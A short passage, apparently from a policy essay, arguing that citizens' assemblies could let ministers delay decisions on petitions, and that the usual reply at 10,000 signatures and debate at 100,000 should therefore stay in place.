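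Ministers might also use the procedure to delay a decision by telling petitioners to wait for the assembly. Petitions should therefore still receive the ordinary reply at 10,000 signatures and debate at 100,000. Opponents of compulsory digital ID won their main concession within four months, by which time an assembly would barely have begun recruiting members.
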